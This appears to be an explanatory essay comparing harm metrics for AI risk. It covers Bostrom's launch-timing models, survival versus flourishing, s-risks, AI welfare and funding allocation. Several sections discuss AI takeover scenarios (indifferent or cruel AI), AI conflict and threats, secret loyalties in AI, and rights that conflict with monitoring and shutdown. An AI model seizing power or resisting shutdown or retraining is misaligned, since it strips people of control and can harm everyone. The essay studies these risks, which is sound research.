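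His first model compares launching immediately with never launching. Let m₀ be a person's yearly chance of death without superintelligence and m₁ the chance after a successful launch. If the yearly chance stays constant at m, remaining life expectancy is 1/m. Let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after the launch, and let x be the probability that the launch kills everyone at once. Never launching gives each person q₀/m₀ quality-adjusted years, and launching gives (1 − x) × q₁/m₁. Launching is therefore better if:

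x < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀)

Bostrom assumes that the average person has 40 years left to live and would have 1,400 after a successful launch of superintelligence. The second figure is how long people would live on average if they always kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. If quality of life stays the same, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, the limit is 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Doubling the quality of life after the launch raises these limits to 98.6% and 66.7%.

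An ordinary discount rate lowers the first limit by more than half. At 3% a year, the 40 years are worth 18.2 years today and the 1,400 years only 32.6, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%.

### How long should people wait?

People can also launch later, when the technology is safer. In Bostrom's timing model, the risk starts at p₀ and safety work removes a fixed share of it, g, each year. If r = −ln(1 − g), a launch after *t* years gives a life expectancy of:

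E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

The first term counts the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of surviving until then by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow if it does. Life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r). After that, another year of waiting lowers life expectancy through ordinary deaths more than it raises it through added safety. If safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 18.6%, which takes eight months from a starting risk of 20%.

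The table gives Bostrom's best waiting times for four combinations of today's risk and how much that risk falls each year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it and adds one.

| Assumption | 20% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, falling 10% | 50% risk, falling 1% | 50% risk, falling 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | launch now | 3.9 years |
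| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years | 3.9 years |
| Life is twice as good after launch | launch now | 6.7 years | launch now | 3.2 years |
| Extra years are worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years | 3.6 years |

Discounting favours waiting, because most of the benefit of a launch is centuries away but the danger is immediate. A better life after the launch favours launching sooner. The last row also favours waiting, because it is calculated on the assumption that ten more years matter less to someone who has 1,390 left than to someone who has 30. That assumption is more realistic than the one in the first row, since few people would stake their remaining years on a coin flip to double them.

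These effects can interact. If life after the launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% shortens the wait in the second column from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

The choice of metric matters most when safety work reduces risk slowly. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the best launch date ranges from now to 29 years away across the four versions. If the risk halves every year, the best launch date is three to four years away in all four.

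Giving extra weight to people who are worse off, as equity weights do in health, would favor an earlier launch. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose from a failed launch, and many of them won't live to see a safer one. What he calls the "full cup" view, that years beyond about 70 add little to a life, favors a later launch. The young then have the most to lose, since a failed launch could kill them before 70, and the main benefit of success, longer life, counts for less. Bostrom rejects this view because much of what people dislike about old age is illness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

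### Does the model exaggerate the cost of waiting?

If people had a constant risk of dying and 40 years left on average, 2.5% would die each year. Among eight billion people, that would be 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the 62 million that Bostrom's daily figure implies. The real rate is about 0.8%, because most people are young enough to have a low risk of dying soon. Their risk rises as they age, so on average they don't live much longer than another 40 years.

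The best launch date depends on how many people die during the wait, so this simplification makes waiting look worse than it is. With today's death rate in the same formula, a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year justifies a wait of about 11 years instead of eight months. The true wait would be a little shorter, because today's population will die at a higher rate as it ages. This correction moves the date more than any of the assumptions in the first column of the table, without any change in ethical values.

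### One risk, three metrics

Suppose superintelligence is ready to launch today with a 10% risk of killing everyone, and a year of safety work would cut the risk to 9%. The table compares launching now with launching in a year. Its last column gives the switching value, which is the share of the risk that the year of safety work would have to remove for the two options to be equally good.

| Metric | Launch now | Launch in a year | Switching value |
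|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years per person alive today, at Bostrom's death rate | 1,260 | 1,244 | 22% |
| Life-years per person alive today, at the current death rate | 1,260 | 1,265 | 6% |
| Expected deaths in the coming year | 800 million | 62 million | waiting always wins |
| Expected share of humanity's future lost | 10% | 9.2% | 1.6% |

Measured in life-years, launching advanced AI now is far better than never launching it, which would leave people with 40 more years each. Whether launching now is better than waiting a year depends on the death rate. At the current death rate, the best launch date is a little over four years away.

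Expected deaths in the coming year are 13 times higher if advanced AI is launched now than if it is delayed, so waiting is better by this metric. But the metric excludes later deaths, so anyone who reapplied it every year would postpone the launch forever. Over periods longer than about 14 years, expected deaths are higher if AI is never launched than if it is launched now with a 10% risk. With no time limit, the count is the same for every option, because everyone alive today dies eventually, even if it takes 1,400 years.

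The last row requires an estimate of the other threats to humanity. GiveWell used one in an early model of the same trade-off, based on a conference held by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median participant put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 19%, of which 5 percentage points came from AI. The other 14 points are equivalent to about 0.18% a year from 2015. GiveWell's model assumes that safe superintelligence would make these other risks negligible, so each year of delay adds a year of exposure to them.

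On this metric, ordinary deaths don't count against waiting, since humanity survives them. The yearly chance of another existential catastrophe replaces the death rate in the formula. Because that chance is small, people should wait until the AI risk has fallen to about 1.7%, which would take 17 years in this example.

The argument can also favour speed. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) concludes that delay tends to reduce total existential risk if AI is dangerous compared with the other threats, and tends to increase it if AI is comparatively safe. It adds that a war during the delay could make AI more dangerous, as could a stockpile of computing power that lets AI improve very suddenly afterwards. Binder's post *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder warns that selfish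 actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk.

Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* made the best-known case for delay. He now summarises it as showing that even very long delays can be best if they lower existential risk, at least from an impersonal view, which also counts people who might exist in the future. Suppose humanity could flourish for a billion years. A ten-million-year delay would use up only 1% of that time, so it would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of reaching the rest from 90% to 91%. On the person-affecting view, the same delay would be worthless, because everyone alive today would die long before it ended.

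### Richer or safer?

Measuring the benefits of AI in money raises a similar problem. Bostrom describes a 2024 model by Jones, the economist who also modelled safety spending. In it, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. How long the planner should run the AI depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

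Suppose, as a simple case, that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and brings a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and that a planner can stop at any time and keep the gains. Another year of AI is worth the risk as long as 10% more consumption adds more than 1% to the value of being alive. A planner who simply added up income would never stop. Now suppose the planner counts wellbeing instead, and a year of life is currently worth six times what people consume in it. If wellbeing rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner should stop after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer and have faced a 33% total risk of extinction. If the value of extra consumption falls faster, in inverse proportion to the square of consumption, the planner should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%.

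Jones's planner accepts much more risk if AI also reduces mortality. Longer lives give people more years to enjoy, so their value doesn't fall the way the value of a second car or a larger house does. Most of the economic case for accepting a large risk therefore depends on medical advances, which Bostrom's model also assumes.

### Slow down now, or pause before release?

A funder could support slower research today or a pause once superintelligence is nearly ready. The later pause does better in Bostrom's more detailed models. He expects safety researchers to learn much faster when they can study the finished system and use it in their work, then slow down again once they have solved the easier problems.

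Bostrom's slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should build the system quickly and then pause before launching it. In one of his scenarios, the necessary technology is five years away and the risk falls by 5% a year until then. Once the system exists, the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, 25% for a year, 5% for five years, and 2% after that. If the risk is 20% today, the best plan is to pause for nine months when the system is ready. If people could also speed up research, the best plan would be to build the system immediately and pause for 1.3 years before launching it.

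The advice changes if the metric is humanity's future. With the same rates of progress and GiveWell's figures for other threats, the pause should last 6.3 years. Speeding up research would become a mistake, because it would raise the total risk of an existential catastrophe from 8.1% to 9.1%. A person-affecting funder would therefore back faster research followed by a short pause, while a funder who cares most about humanity's survival would oppose faster research and want a much longer pause. Both could support preparations for a pause before release, such as an agreement between leading companies to stop large training runs for a fixed time.

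Bostrom invented the rates of progress, and better evidence could change these results. If medicine made people nearly ageless before the launch, far fewer people would die during the wait. In a scenario where the system already exists and the risk starts at 50%, such medicine lengthens his recommended pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. If AI systems short of superintelligence spread new biological weapons, the pause should be shorter.

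He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. Research could move to secret or military programmes, a temporary ban could become permanent, or an early pause could seem pointless and make people unwilling to accept a later one. He thinks a pause by a single leading company is less dangerous in these respects than a government ban, because the company's pause ends when a competitor catches up. But he notes that the leaders were only a few months ahead, which would leave little time for safety work.

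### Would you let 97% of people die?

The life-year metric treats a 97% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. Bostrom notes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that the risk in his model can stand for either. A commenter on the online version therefore imagines a deal in which 97% of people die today and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy rises from 40 years to 42, so the deal is worth accepting by this metric, but most people would find it horrifying. The commenter argues that Bostrom's gamble, which risks everyone's death, is even worse for anyone who cares at all about future generations, because the surviving 3% in the deal could rebuild.

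Bostrom replied that the 97% figure is meant to show only when a launch would raise life expectancy, not what risk is acceptable. He added that killing people deliberately may be worse than allowing a technology to develop, and that the deal makes people's lives extremely unequal, while in his gamble everyone shares the same fate. These are good reasons to treat the cases differently, but each relies on something that a total of life-years leaves out. His later models have a milder form of the same problem. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the best time to launch under the basic timing model is when there is still a 32% chance that everyone will die.

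Critics also question whether most people would get the longer life, since AI companies or governments might keep the best treatments for a small elite. At a 10% risk, launching raises average life expectancy even if only one survivor in 300 gets 1,400 years and everyone else gets no benefit. A typical person would then lose four years of life expectancy, because they would take the same risk for nothing. With a 3% discount rate, about one survivor in seven would have to benefit for the average to rise. The calculation is the same if everyone would get the treatment but there is only a one-in-seven chance that it works.

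### What else do people want?

Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, argues that most people don't want what the model maximises. He expects the average person would find it absurd to be asked whether they would accept a 20% or even a 1% risk of dying in an AI disaster in 2030 in exchange for a thousand years of life. Many people also want their children to grow up, humanity to continue, and the world to remain one they understand, and QALYs leave out most of these wishes.

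Bostrom thinks concern for relatives roughly cancels out, because grandparents may want a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, while younger people may want an earlier one to save their parents. Haggstrom objects that this covers only people alive today and leaves out his own concern for future generations. Another commenter doubts that such concern is strong in practice, since people are having fewer children and have done little about climate change. This behavior is evidence that people don't give the distant future very large weight, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to extinction.

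Haggstrom also wants the launch to depend on informed consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, and suggests requiring a solid majority of the world's population instead. This condition limits who may take a risk but doesn't measure how bad the outcome would be, so it isn't a harm metric, and a launch could fail it even if it raised everyone's life expectancy.

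Bostrom says in the online discussion that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance". He sees the person-affecting view as one possible part of a more complex morality, and his paper endorses no particular policy. Haggstrom still fears that policymakers will remember the surgery comparison and forget the qualifications.

Giving even a small weight to future generations would greatly lengthen the recommended delay. Another commenter recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With a 20% risk that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008.

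## What changes if the metric counts the quality of the future, suffering or AI systems?

One reason to delay advanced AI is to protect humanity's future, but that future could be wonderful, mediocre or full of misery. A wider metric can count how good life will be, how much suffering it will contain, and how much AI systems are harmed. Each addition changes which AI safety work comes first.

### Losing everyone and losing almost everyone

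In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He wrote that destroying mankind would be "much worse than most people think" (quoted in Philosophy Now's *What's The Worst That Could Happen?*). He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, and he expected most people to disagree.

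With eight billion people alive, the first war kills 7.92 billion and the second kills all 8 billion, so the second is only 1% worse when measured by deaths. But if the survivors of the first war recover, only the second deprives humanity of its future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites Bostrom's conservative estimate that this future could contain 10^16 lives, more than a million for each person alive today.

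They also tested Parfit's prediction, using a catastrophe that kills 80% of people instead of 99%. The table shows how many people thought the step from 80% to 100% was worse than the step from no catastrophe to 80%. It leaves out the minority who didn't rank "no catastrophe" as the best outcome and extinction as the worst.

| Version of the question | British public | American public |
|---|---|---|
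| No further information | 23% | 19% |
| The catastrophe sterilises people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% |
| A reminder to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Humanity reaches a utopia unless it goes extinct | 77% | 67% |

Most people seem to think first of the victims and to agree with Parfit only when they know the future will be very good. The last version guarantees a utopia, which no funder can be sure of.

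Resilience work, which helps people survive a disaster and rebuild, can rank very differently on these two metrics. The next table uses invented figures for three programmes that cost the same. "Future saved" is the expected share of humanity's future value each programme protects.

| Programme | Expected deaths prevented | Future saved if survivors rebuild fully | Future saved if rebuilding loses a fifth of the value |
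|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency food, which cuts the chance of a famine that kills 99% by 0.1 points | 7.9 million | 0 | 0.020% |
| Extinction prevention, which cuts that risk by 0.01 points | 800,000 | 0.010% | 0.010% |
| A refuge, with a 0.02% chance that its 10,000 residents outlive everyone else | 2 | 0.020% | 0.016% |

Emergency food ranks first when the metric is deaths. When the metric is future value, it ranks last if survivors would rebuild fully, but first if a near-extinction disaster would permanently lower the value of the future by more than about 17%. *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to expect lasting damage. A disaster could destroy existing democracies, and the culture that followed might be less trusting and less open to moral argument. For many risks, including pandemics, a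 disaster that leaves survivors is also far more likely than extinction.

Human extinction might be less bad than Parfit thought, depending on whose future counts. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, asks why people who care about the very distant future have turned to other risks. In reply, the philosopher William MacAskill estimates a less than 1% chance that an event before 2100 will stop life from Earth ever reaching the stars. He expects that an AI that took over would reach them itself, and that another intelligent species would probably evolve if a pandemic killed all humans. If he is right, the case for funding refuges is weaker for funders who value any intelligent civilisation, but not for those who care specifically about humanity.

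### Surviving or flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, divides the expected value of the future into two factors:

value of the future = S × F

S is the probability of surviving this century without an existential catastrophe, which includes a takeover by misaligned AI as well as extinction. F, for flourishing, is the expected value of the future if we survive, as a share of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. MacAskill illustrates this with an S of 80% and an F of 10%, which he says are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1 = 8% of the best feasible one. Guaranteeing survival would raise this to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much.

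No programme could do either, but the model also works for small changes. If research on controlling AI raises the chance of survival by 0.1 percentage points, it adds 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.01% of the best feasible future. Work on how people will use AI adds more if it raises F from 10% to more than 10.0125%.

In general, if two programmes each remove the same small share of what is missing from S and from F, the ratio of their benefits is:

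gain from flourishing / gain from survival = [S/(1 − S)] / [F/(1 − F)]

Improving the future therefore gains more whenever S is greater than F. Someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of surviving, and would achieve 80% of what is possible if it did, gets a ratio of 0.25 and should put survival first. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives plausible ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 and suggests about 100 as a working figure.

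Forethought also guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival, but 10 to 100 times harder to improve. It concludes only that the two deserve similar priority. With a hundredfold advantage in scale, work on flourishing would have to be 1,000 to 10,000 times harder before survival came first. Nobody has measured how much any programme improves the distant future, so even a margin this wide is uncertain.

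Survival work may also be less valuable than it looks because badly run worlds tend to face a higher risk of catastrophe. In one of Forethought's examples, the world is equally likely to be well run, with an F of 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with an F of 1% and a 38% risk. If an intervention prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that it did so in the badly run world. The future it saved therefore has an expected value of 1.9%, about a fifth of the 10% average across the two worlds.

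Raising the chance of survival can lower the expected value of the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) describes a hypothetical world government that would remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism but permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5% through authoritarian control. With eight billion people alive, it would prevent 80 million expected deaths, so it is clearly worthwhile if the metric is deaths. If the metric is future value, it does more harm than good, because a guaranteed 95% of civilisation's value is worse than a 99% chance of all of it.

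Preventing dictatorship therefore ranks higher. A bloodless coup by someone who controlled the most powerful AI would add nothing to a count of deaths, but it could ruin the future for as long as the regime lasted. Possible safeguards include testing AI systems for secret loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers. Forethought also favours expiry dates for major new laws and early agreements on who may claim resources in space.

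A metric that counts the quality of the future favours technical research on giving AI good values, as well as on making it accept correction. An AI adviser with good character could help its users make better decisions, and even if such a system took over, it might leave people free to run their own societies on Earth. But the two aims can conflict, because an AI that acts on its own moral judgment is harder to predict. Forethought considers this a potentially major trade-off and still wants research on keeping AI under control.

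Hutchinson's main concern is that most attempts to shape the distant future "wash out" within years or centuries, while extinction is permanent. AI could weaken this objection by letting a dictator live indefinitely or by enforcing laws forever. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the argument in *Beyond Existential Risk*, argues that most changes that permanently prevent the best futures may remove over 90% of the future's value. These changes would then already count as existential catastrophes, and a funder focused on existential risk would work on them anyway. Another commenter points out that rival countries can agree to avoid destroying the world much more easily than they can agree on what to do with it.

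The comparison also depends on how the default future is valued. The model measures shortfalls from the best feasible future, so a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people might count as a near-total failure. *Beyond Existential Risk* concedes that, by common sense, such a world has much of the value of the best possible one, and that nobody should accept a 99.9% risk of painless extinction for a chance at a better one. If value has a ceiling close to that world, F could be high and survival would usually matter more. The paper argues that uncertainty about such questions still leaves plenty of value between the extremes.

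Some people's priorities have already changed. MacAskill surveyed 16 participants at a summit on existential security in February 2026. They ranked human power grabs using AI first out of nine areas, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth. The sample is tiny and self-selected, and the choice of metric may not explain the ranking. Hutchinson thinks people have also become more hopeful about alignment and more worried about American politics. MacAskill estimates that these funders still spend 10 to 100 times more on AI safety than on preventing extreme concentrations of power.

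### Giving suffering extra weight

S-risks, or suffering risks, are risks of suffering on a scale that matters even compared with the whole long-term future. DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several moral views that put them first. Some give suffering more weight than happiness. Others hold that no amount of happiness can compensate for the worst suffering, or that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy one is at best neutral.

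An invented example shows how the weight on suffering changes priorities. Suppose that, if humanity survives, its future will contain on average 100 units of good and five of suffering, and that each unit of suffering counts *w* times as much as a unit of good. A programme that lowers the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.01 × (100 − 5w). A programme that prevents conflict between AI systems, and so avoids an expected 0.1 units of suffering, is worth 0.1w.

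| Weight on suffering | Extinction prevention | Conflict prevention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.4 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | −0.50 | 3.0 |

The programmes tie at a weight of about 6.7. MacAskill's estimate, which allows for uncertainty between moral views, is roughly 4 to 10, so either programme could come first on these figures. He suspects that work on good futures generally matters more than work on s-risks, because he expects missed opportunities to be more common than the creation of suffering and thinks s-risks are hard to reduce.

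People with suffering-focused views worry about conflict between AI systems because a powerful system might create suffering deliberately, for example to carry out a threat. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes research on reducing such conflict and promoting cooperation. The centre sought $400,000 to meet its 2026 budget, which suggests that the field is small.

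Some proposals would change AI systems' preferences. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* suggests making them less "fussy", meaning easier to satisfy. An AI that gains little from extra resources, or has something to lose in a fight, should be more willing to compromise. DiGiovanni also lists better security and coordination between AI companies, as well as social norms against risking large-scale suffering. He argues that aligning AI with human intentions is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent s-risks, partly because a cruel person could control an obedient system.

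The best argument for this approach is that people who disagree about what makes a future good mostly agree that extreme suffering is bad. Avoiding the worst outcomes may also be easier than creating a utopia. DiGiovanni uses factory farming as an example of how progress can multiply suffering. Meat production killed at least 10 billion land animals a year from 1970 onwards, and about 70 billion a year by 2020.

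The last row of the table shows the most serious moral objection. Above a weight of 20, letting humanity die out looks better than saving it, even if most people's lives would be happy. People also disagree about how likely these disasters are. Sotala and Gloor argued in 2017 that s-risks are about as probable and severe as extinction risks, but DiGiovanni considers the worst s-risks much less likely than extinction. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* doubts that huge numbers of future beings would have lives not worth living, because they could choose to die. But farm animals can't make that choice, and AI systems might not be able to either.

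### If AI systems can be harmed

The expert survey described earlier had no column for harm to AI systems. Adding one requires estimating the probability that they can be harmed, deciding how to count them and judging how bad each harm is. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer. Forethought expects almost all beings to be digital eventually, because digital beings can multiply faster than people, live in more environments and use less energy. That forecast concerns the distant future, so it gives a funder little help with the systems in use now.

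A funder can still use a switching value to see how likely AI suffering would have to be for AI welfare work to come first. Suppose a $10 million programme improves conditions for 10 million running copies of an AI model. If the copies can suffer, each gains the equivalent of a tenth of a healthy life-year, for a total of a million life-years. The hypothetical limits on AI companions described earlier saved 5,100 life-years for the same money, so the AI welfare programme comes first if the probability that the copies can suffer is above about 0.5%. The survey expert who was more than 99.999% sure that AI welfare was no problem would expect the programme to save fewer than ten life-years.

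How to count the copies matters even more. If identical copies are a single subject, the programme saves a tenth of a life-year at most, so no probability could justify it. The total could be far above a million life-years if every conversation has a separate subject.

Counting AI systems in the metric adds interventions ranging from research on AI consciousness to legal rights. 80,000 Hours' *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* argues that research could help people take AI interests into account when they make momentous decisions. AI companies could appoint staff to work on AI welfare, as Anthropic has, or let systems ask to be switched off. Stronger proposals would let AI systems own property, earn wages or vote.

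These rights can conflict with safety measures. Researchers often want to monitor an AI, shut it down and retrain it if it misbehaves, and any of these might harm a system that has interests. Forethought warns that giving AI too many rights too early could increase the risk of losing control. If AI systems had full voting rights, they would also soon outnumber human voters.

Suppose a right would give a billion AI systems a tenth of a healthy life-year each, but raise the chance of a takeover that kills everyone by 0.01 percentage points. At an average of 32.5 remaining years per person, the added risk means people lose 26 million expected life-years. The AI systems gain 100 million if they can suffer, so the right is worthwhile only if the probability that they can is above 26%. The welfare programme, which carried no such risk, was worthwhile above a probability of only 0.5%.

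Some rights for AI systems could improve safety. An AI that earns wages and expects decent treatment has less reason to seize power, and having to pay AI workers could slow dangerously fast acceleration in AI research. A funder unsure whether AI systems can suffer could start with rights like these, and support laws that expire unless legislators renew them.

The case for including AI systems is that, if they can suffer, leaving them out could mean ignoring most of the harm in the world. Companies may also train them not to ask for rights, so the absence of such requests would prove little. But the result would then depend almost entirely on how likely AI systems are to suffer and how many of them there are, and nobody knows how to establish either. A large enough count could make a tiny probability outweigh every human life, much like the appeal to infinite value in the debate over extinction.

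### Where the rankings agree

The table applies these metrics to four possible disasters. The last column assumes that AI systems can suffer.

| Disaster | Deaths | Value of the future | Suffering | Harm to AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pandemic kills everyone | Worst possible | Very bad, unless another civilisation replaces ours | Terrible now, but may prevent later suffering | Small |
| A dictator uses AI to seize power without bloodshed | Not counted | Very bad if permanent | Depends on the dictator | Depends on the dictator |
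| An indifferent AI takes over and fills space with lifeless machinery | Possibly everyone | Very bad | Could be less than in a human future | Small |
| A cruel or vengeful AI takes over | Possibly everyone | Very bad | Worst possible | Potentially enormous |

Only the last disaster is bad on every metric, although its death toll is uncertain. MacAskill thinks there is at least a 50% chance, and perhaps 80%, that humanity would survive beyond 2100 if AI disempowered it. A commenter replied that a takeover would probably kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%. Even if nobody died, a cruel AI could cause immense suffering, so a funder can oppose this outcome without first deciding how to combine the metrics.

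People who agree that an AI takeover would be a disaster may still disagree about which prevention work to fund. Someone counting deaths should mainly want to make any takeover less likely. Someone focused on suffering might pay more for research that makes AI less vengeful, even if it doesn't change the chance of a takeover.

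## How can money be allocated when metrics disagree?

Funders who find several harm metrics plausible can give each one some influence over the budget. The Cross-Cause Fund, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities (2026) launched in May, does this with donations, which it divides among eight other funds: two for global health, three for animal welfare, and one each for AI safety, biosecurity and nuclear weapons policy. Webster reports in *Cross-Cause Fund* that the first payout was more than $700,000.

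### From chicken-years to a single score

In Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, researchers first estimate what each fund achieves in units that suit its work. For health funds, they estimate years of life saved, years of disability averted and increases in income. For animal funds, they estimate years of suffering averted, separately for each species. For catastrophe funds, they estimate the expected years of human life added. They run thousands or even millions of simulations to get a range of possible results for each fund.

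The researchers then define several worldviews. Each combines moral weights, time weights and attitudes to risk, and is used to score every fund. Some of the distinctions are subtle. For example, a chicken with a 50% chance of feeling as much pain as a person has the same expected weight as one that certainly feels half as much, but a risk-averse donor would rather help the second.

In the simplest version of the model, the score for one effect of a fund is:

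score = moral weight × Σ (effect in period *t* × time weight for period *t*)

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* gives examples using data from March 2026. One worldview counts only humans and weights the next five years at 1, falling to 0.1 for anything more than 500 years away. GiveWell's fund saves 11,706 life-years in the first five years, 910 in the next five, 325 in the following ten and 65 in the 80 years after that. With time weights of 1, 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7, these life-years add up to about 12,900. Counting reduced disability and higher incomes raises the fund's total score to about 20,000.

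Finally, the researchers assign each worldview a credence, which is how likely they think it is to be right, and combine the scores into one allocation. They spend a hypothetical budget of $200 million in steps of $2 million, lowering a fund's score after each grant it receives because its best opportunities have already been funded. They do this with six aggregation methods, then average the six allocations, weighting each by their confidence in the method.

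### How the distant future takes over

In the worldview above, the biosecurity fund scores about 10^31, because preventing extinction would allow about 10^32 years of future life. GiveWell's fund could score higher only if the weight on effects beyond 500 years were below about 2 × 10^−28. A donor with this worldview who gives those effects a weight of even one in a million will therefore fund biosecurity.

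A donor's attitude to risk can reverse this result. An "upside-sceptical" donor distrusts the most optimistic simulations, so they give full weight to results up to the 97.5th percentile, but only 10% at the 98.25th, 1% at the 99th and zero by the 99.9th.

| Fund | Score if risk-neutral | Score if upside-sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 1.12 × 10^31 | −5.2 × 10^29 |
| Nuclear weapons policy | 1.11 × 10^31 | −5.2 × 10^29 |
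| AI safety | 1.1 × 10^30 | −2.7 × 10^31 |
| GiveWell | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The upside-sceptical calculation can give a negative score to a project with a positive expected value. Suppose a project has a 2% chance of adding 1,000 units of value and a 1% chance of losing 500, and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 15. The upside-sceptical calculation leaves out nearly all of the possible gain but includes all of the possible loss, so the score falls to about −4.

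Rethink Priorities then combines the two attitudes, with different results depending on the method.

| Credences | Method | Budget | Allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% risk-neutral | Highest score | $10 million | All to biosecurity |
| 100% risk-neutral | Highest score | $100 million | $60 million to biosecurity, $40 million to nuclear |
| 100% upside-sceptical | Highest score | $10 million | All to GiveWell |
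| 20% risk-neutral, 80% upside-sceptical | Separate budgets | $10 million | $2 million to biosecurity, $8 million to GiveWell |
| 20% risk-neutral, 80% upside-sceptical | Highest average score | $10 million | All to biosecurity |

The last method, which philosophers call maximising expected choiceworthiness, averages each fund's scores across worldviews, weighted by the donor's credence in each. Biosecurity scores highest even though the donor is 80% confident in a worldview in which it is harmful, because its possible gains are so much larger. By the scores above, GiveWell would score highest only if the donor's credence in risk neutrality fell below about 4%. The AI safety fund receives nothing in any of these cases, and its average score is positive only if that credence is above 96%.

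With separate budgets, no worldview can take more than its share. The fund launched with 14 worldviews. Five of them, with a combined credence of 30%, ignored all effects more than 100 years away. If Rethink Priorities used only separate budgets, those five would direct $60 million of the $200 million. Averaging the scores would give them almost no influence. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant note in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars using something like this proportional approach.

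### Averaging or bargaining?

The mitigations invented earlier show how these methods would work with two harm metrics. For $10 million, the pathogen safeguards prevent 100 deaths and save 3,000 healthy life-years, while the limits on AI companions prevent two deaths and save 5,100 life-years. Suppose a funder thinks deaths and life-years are equally likely to be the right metric, and that smaller grants achieve proportionally less.

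To average the scores, the funder must decide how many units on one metric equal one on the other, which is the exchange rate the funder was unsure about. When a life-year is worth one point, the pathogen safeguards come first only if a death is worth more than about 21 points, the same switching value as before.

Bargaining avoids this problem. In Nash bargaining, named after the mathematician John Nash, the funder imagines one negotiator for each metric and chooses the allocation that maximises:

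(D − D₀) × (L − L₀)

D is the number of deaths prevented and L is the number of life-years saved. D₀ and L₀ are the values of D and L if the negotiators make no deal. If the credences differ, each bracket is raised to the power of its credence. Measuring L in days instead of years would multiply every product by the same number, so it wouldn't change the result.

| Method | Pathogen safeguards | Companion limits | Deaths prevented | Life-years saved |
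|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, one point per death | $0 | $10 million | 2 | 5,100 |
| Average, 30 points per death | $10 million | $0 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Separate budgets | $5 million | $5 million | 51 | 4,050 |
| Bargaining, no money without a deal | $10 million | $0 | 100 | 3,000 |
| Bargaining, separate budgets without a deal | $5 million | $5 million | 51 | 4,050 |

If neither programme gets money without a deal, all of it goes to the pathogen safeguards, because they still achieve 59% of the best possible result in life-years, while the companion limits achieve only 2% of the best possible result in deaths. If the negotiators would otherwise have separate budgets, they keep the even split, because neither can gain without the other losing. Both would prefer a third programme that prevented 70 deaths and saved 4,500 life-years for the same money. They would agree to fund it if they bargained,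 but it would go unfunded if they kept separate budgets.

Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* favours bargaining because it keeps the whole budget from going to one extreme worldview. The main objection is that one worldview sometimes has more at stake. If a decision could affect trillions of future people, a method that ignores the size of the stakes may give them too little weight. But a funder who uses those numbers has to trust both a forecast of life centuries from now and the moral view that those lives matter.

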